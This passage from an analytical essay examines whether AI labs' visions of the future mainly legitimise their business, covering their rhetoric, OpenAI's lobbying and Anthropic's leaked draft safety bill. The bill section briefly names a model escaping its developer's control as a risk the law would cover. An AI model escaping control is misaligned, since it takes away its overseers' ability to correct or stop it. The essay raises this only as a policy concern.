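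A much shorter text is more likely to have changed what a government did. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the next day that his government was looking at the issue very carefully. A week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed, had met him in Downing Street the week before the statement appeared, and may already have persuaded him.

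### Tone, concreteness or access?

| Document | Tone | Concreteness | Authors' access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI contest, 2022 | Hopeful | High on daily life | Mostly outsiders | Prizes and a podcast |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Warning | Very low | Heads of labs | Prime minister's reply, then a summit |
| Buterin's d/acc, 2023 | Hopeful | Names technologies | Rich donor | Start-up programme, his own grants |
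| "Situational Awareness", 2024 | Warning, call to race | High | Former OpenAI researcher | A hedge fund |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Mostly warning | Very high | Former OpenAI researcher, press | Read by Vance |
| Foresight's scenarios, 2025 | Hopeful | Milestones to 2035 | Nonprofit and its advisers | Forecasting questions |

Concreteness doesn't explain the difference, since the 22-word extinction statement had no details, while Foresight's scenarios had timelines and milestones. Detail may matter more after a reader has decided to act, because writing a law requires more detail than the statement gave.

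Whether a scenario is a warning or a hopeful vision seems to matter more. Officials are used to responding to threats, and they can expect blame if they ignore a warning that comes true, but hardly anyone will blame them for ignoring a utopia. Amodei thinks a "sci-fi" tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space exploration, also makes people take visions less seriously. But *AI 2027* reads much like science fiction too, and that didn't put Vance off.

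The AI Futures Project has published a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*, and a darker one, *AI 2027*, which allow a rough comparison. They have similar authors, and *AI 2040* is at least as detailed. In South Korea, Lee (2026), in *AGI 시대는 유토피아인가 디스토피아인가*, presented *AI 2040* beside Amodei's essay as one of two possible utopias. No official as senior as Vance seems to have said publicly that they have read it. Tone may not be the reason, because *AI 2040* is also newer and its proposals would be very difficult for governments to carry out.

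Access is the most convincing explanation for who gets a hearing. The heads of labs could meet Sunak, and Kokotajlo's past at OpenAI made him interesting to a columnist Vance follows. Officials also pay attention to scenarios they helped write. Britain's Government Office for Science worked with two other parts of government on *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it wants departments to use as a "shared baseline". Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted the exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. These scenarios are for testing policies and preparing for threats, so an advocate who wants officials to consider a good future might do better to join such an exercise than to publish another essay.

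Events can matter more than anything an author does. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi et al., 2026) rejects the claim that AGI is about to destroy humanity, but describes how the press and lawmakers took up that claim in the autumn of 2026. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The paper traces the outcry to a series of security incidents, above all the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and others had made similar arguments for years, but until that summer they had no such attack to point to.

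## Are the visions mainly legitimation?

Critics suspect that the labs' visions mainly legitimize what the companies already intend to do, because Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg each describe a future in which their own company has sold a great deal. William MacAskill also writes about a better future, but he has no model to sell. Some critics base their suspicion on the wording of the texts, and others on how the companies behave when legislators propose rules.

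### Four moves in two essays

Barkett compared Altman's "The Intelligence Age" with Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and found the same four rhetorical moves in both, although he thinks one author writes like a prophet and the other like a scientist.

In the self-exemption move, an author disowns the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei complained about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicted a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Barkett's example from Altman is much weaker. When Altman writes "It will not be an entirely positive story, but the upside is so tremendous", he admits there are risks but doesn't disown the role of prophet.

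Barkett calls the next move teleological naturalization, which means presenting AGI as the next stage of history instead of the result of choices by particular companies and investors. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will", as if the route existed before anyone chose it. Amodei writes that democracy and Enlightenment values are "where humanity was already headed", and expects AI to get us there sooner. A reader who accepts either account may conclude that opposing AGI is pointless or even wrong.

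Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a problem and then carrying on as if it made little difference. Altman discusses lost jobs in one paragraph, writing "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and adding that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei takes limits more seriously, listing five things that could hold AI back, such as the slow pace of physical experiments. But after estimating that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, he says he is open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea of 1,000 years of progress in the same period.

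Implicit indispensability means that an author makes his company seem necessary while hardly mentioning it. Barkett points out that "we" can switch between meaning humanity and meaning the company without the reader noticing. Altman writes in his post that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into intelligent machines, which makes it sound as if everyone owns the chips. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and ends by writing that "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real". Neither mentions competitors, revenue or what he owes his investors.

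The quotations show a pattern, but they don't establish that the essays won anyone's consent. Barkett says he studied how the chief executives wrote, not how readers responded. He also compared the two executives only with each other. Sylvester Baxter, who helped found the first Bellamy club and had no company to protect, was already telling audiences in 1891 that the age was moving toward public ownership. If campaigners and novelists use the same techniques, these may just be habits of people who write persuasively about the future. Barkett thinks the similarity comes from the position that OpenAI and Anthropic share. To test that, he would need essays by optimists who don't run AI companies.

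### Promises and warnings

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Nobody can say exactly what AGI will do, so people can use it to justify almost any expense or harm in the meantime. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the harm data centres do to the climate because he thought AGI was more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute also argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for ever more computing power, and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm existing systems cause.

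The paper argues less convincingly that talk of AGI hides how shallow current models are. It cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have become far more capable since then, and companies' promises of AGI may be coming true even if they also serve the companies' interests.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, James O'Sullivan extends the charge to warnings. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, calls the statements of Altman and Musk about superintelligence "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by warning of a catastrophe while racing to build the machine that might cause it, they make themselves look like indispensable guardians who need huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, people talk less about warehouse workers whose every movement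 an algorithm already tracks. He also notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century, which is soon enough to justify investment now but too far away for anyone to have to answer for the prediction.

Almost nothing could count as evidence against this argument. If promises of paradise and warnings of extinction are both legitimation, then so is anything else a lab's chief executive could write. Paul Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, makes an argument with the same problem in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (2026). He criticises OpenAI for opposing binding safety rules, but when the company does support audits, he suspects it of wanting rules that only rich companies can meet.

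O'Sullivan's theory also doesn't fit well with who gives the warnings. Most heads of the largest technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have played down the risk of extinction, even though they would gain just as much from investment and light regulation. And when fear of superintelligence spread in the autumn of 2026, Sanders and Casar responded with a bill to ban the technology, a result that companies are unlikely to want from their marketing.

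### What OpenAI proposed and what it opposed

A company's response to a legislator who offers roughly what it asked for is better evidence of its intentions than what it writes. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 can be tested this way because it includes specific policies, such as audits of advanced models and reports of safety incidents.

Salvaggio called the paper a "policymercial" partly because some sections read like advertising. In one, OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start companies with AI handling the overhead, but gives government no specific role. In another, it compares access to AI with access to electricity and suggests subsidies that would help people use products like its own.

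Salvaggio's more serious complaint is that OpenAI had already opposed much of what it was now proposing. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols before release, and would have set up a public computing cluster. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a state rather than the federal government making these rules.

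That defence is harder to apply to the next California bill, SB 53, which was milder. It requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. While legislators were still negotiating the bill, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a scheme such as the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that worked on the bill, thought this could exempt OpenAI from the main requirements. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later said the company had "worked to improve" SB 53.

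In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI during dinner. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports his claim that the company demanded all his private communications about SB 53 and used its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk in that lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it, which he said companies normally use subpoenas to find out. Encode said it had no money from Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask about funding, but the connection between a state safety bill and a dispute over the company's founding agreement is less clear.

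One of the sharpest objections came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. He wrote publicly that he was possibly risking his whole career, warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and appealed to its duty to "all of humanity". The mission therefore gave an employee grounds for criticising his employer in public, though a purely cosmetic statement might do the same. According to Calvin, OpenAI had not replied since Encode refused to hand over any documents, but there is no evidence that Achiam's protest was the reason for its silence.

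Some of OpenAI's leaders also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the network's largest donors. So are Marc Andreessen, whose donations are consistent with his manifesto, and his business partner Ben Horowitz. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each.

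Brockman's donations fit much less well with OpenAI's paper. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety and transparency law, who was running for Congress. In April, Calvin said he hoped the paper meant an end to attacks on "politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing", but the attacks continued. By the June primary, the network had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, about eight times the value of the model credits OpenAI offered to people researching its proposals. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

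Brockman can spend his own money without speaking for OpenAI. But Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that Lehane is considered a force behind this lobbying and that his global affairs team wrote the paper. This is the best evidence for the charge by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote on X that the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Changes as large as a new tax system won't happen unless somebody fights for them. Leicht said he would think better of the paper if the industry used its lobbyists and political money to promote the paper's agenda.

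Other readers still saw some value in the paper. Lucia Velasco, formerly head of AI policy at a United Nations technology office, told Goldman that OpenAI was right that governments were behind, and that most still treated a structural change in the economy as a technology problem. She wanted people to take the paper seriously without letting OpenAI end the discussion it had started. Calvin, despite the subpoena, called the paper a real improvement on the company's vaguer earlier documents. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, gave OpenAI credit for writing the ideas down, but said she had notes of people making the same points at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024.

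### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic has cultivated a different reputation, as the lab that asks for stricter rules, and has backed that position with money. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival to Leading the Future, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

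On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. The law would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

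Many safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standard. A lab could also pay its evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, so evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

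A month before the leak, Amodei had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators get the same access as employees. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said those ideas were too new for the company to have turned into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the draft translated a framework Anthropic had published months earlier. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody opens a negotiation by asking for everything they want, but he reads the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for far too little.

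This is some evidence that the company asks for less in private than in public, though the draft was not all self-serving. Hashim preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also had a reason to want judges involved, because the Commerce Department had restricted its models earlier that year. A court hearing would protect a reckless lab as much as one targeted by officials with a grudge.

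Because Anthropic had publicly asked for strict rules, the leak hurt it much more than it would have hurt a company that never had. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Within four days, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". A reputation for safety may win a company some trust, but people then expect the company to live up to it.

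### Were they timed for investors?

If the visions are mainly for show, we would expect them to appear when a company needs goodwill. Several did:

| Document | Date | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age" | September 2024 | OpenAI was closing a round of about $6 billion |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic the next month |
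| Meta, *Personal Superintelligence* | July 2025 | Meta reported quarterly results the same day |
| OpenAI, *Industrial policy* | April 2026 | OpenAI was preparing to list its shares |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | July 2026 | Nothing similar; the group has no shares to sell |

Most of this evidence from timing is weaker than it looks, because a notable event is nearly always close to the publication date. Suppose a critic is suspicious of any document published within a month of a funding round, a set of results, a vote on a bill or a bad news story. If a company has six such events a year, spread evenly, every day of the year falls within a month of one. Altman's post also came out six days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a determined critic could call that timing suspicious too.

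Zuckerberg, by contrast, almost certainly chose the date of his first letter with investors in mind. It came out on a day when Meta reported its results, which happens on only four of about 250 trading days a year, so a randomly chosen trading day would have had a 1.6% chance of being one of them. Daly was similarly suspicious of Zuckerberg's longer letter of August 2026, calling it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*.

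OpenAI's paper came out on the same day as a long *New Yorker* investigation that questioned Altman's trustworthiness. The company probably knew the article was coming, since magazines usually check facts with the people they write about. It may have chosen the date to compete for attention, but it could not have written thirteen pages of policy overnight. The timing may show whom OpenAI hoped to reach, but it is much weaker evidence of why the company holds the views in the paper.

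### Sincere and convenient

Amodei anticipated this charge, writing in 2024 that he had avoided discussing AI's benefits because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". Barkett treats this as part of the technique, since a writer who names the danger seems more trustworthy, but he doesn't accuse Amodei of bad faith. Anthropic had been raising money for three years before the essay appeared, so Amodei could have written it much sooner if he had only wanted an advertisement. But saying little about the benefits had suited Anthropic, because its selling point was caution.

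What people wrote when they didn't expect the public to read it is better evidence of sincerity. In emails from years before they had a product, OpenAI's founders discussed an AI that would benefit everyone, as well as plans to use the mission to attract staff. The leaders' taste in fiction is also evidence of sincerity, but it is weak because naming a favourite author is easy. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, note that Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jeff Bezos have all said they like Iain M. Banks's novels, which are set in a utopia called the Culture. Amodei discusses one of them at the end of his essay.

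Visions can be sincere and still be mainly legitimation, because investors help decide who gets to run a large lab. If two founders each ask for $10 billion, and one is convinced that AGI will cure most diseases while the other doubts it, the believer will probably make the better case and get the money. After a few rounds of this, the people running the largest labs will tend to sincerely believe what their investors like to hear.

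Whether a vision is mainly legitimation therefore depends less on whether its author is honest than on whether the author acts on it when that is inconvenient. OpenAI's policy paper does badly by this standard, since people close to the company worked against laws that resembled the paper's proposals. *Machines of Loving Grace* does somewhat better. Anthropic has given up revenue for reasons that match the essay's politics, though it might have done so anyway, and the leaked bill concerned safety rules that the essay hardly discusses. The charge of legitimation fits Andreessen's manifesto least well, because he openly wants less regulation and pays for campaigns to get it.

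### Does legitimation work?

Trump expected people to like AI better if they shared in its success. The elections of November 2026 were a good opportunity to see whether the visions had already made people like it better. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

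The labs had tried to answer some of these complaints in their visions. OpenAI wrote in its policy paper that data centres should "pay their own way" so that households wouldn't subsidise them, and Zuckerberg's second letter covered electricity prices and bonuses for teachers. Residents have little reason to rely on such assurances if they can't check them. Nemitz describes how Microsoft and a trade group secured an EU rule that keeps individual data centres' environmental figures confidential, although that was not OpenAI's doing and didn't affect American voters.

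The industry's candidates did poorly too. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by Public First also lost, so the losses were probably partly due to a bad year for the party. Sledge's analysis of spending before the election is more revealing. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Altman said in October that the industry's money in politics was clearly not working.

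None of this measures the effect of the essays. Local ballot measures usually come about because residents have already organised against a project, so the 41 places were not typical of the country. Few of their voters can have read *Machines of Loving Grace*, and some who dislike a nearby data centre may use ChatGPT every day. Opposition might also have been even stronger if the labs had promised nothing. A pollster could test for an effect by showing some respondents a passage from one of the visions, then asking all respondents how much they trust the company behind it.

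The visions may even have added to the hostility. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike systems "that no one asked for" and that their makers say will automate jobs and might kill everyone. Altman meant to reassure people when he wrote that we wouldn't run out of things to do, but someone worried about rent could easily take him to mean that their job will disappear.

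Legitimation seems to work much better on people who deal with the companies directly. Cimino said Anthropic drafted its bill because federal policymakers wanted to know what its published framework would look like as law, an invitation few nonprofits receive. Trump's accord in September left the labs largely to police themselves. Investors have been the most receptive, valuing OpenAI at $850 billion by June 2026. Investors can profit from AI even if most of the promised society never arrives, while a family beside a new data centre has to live with it now and wait for the promised cures.
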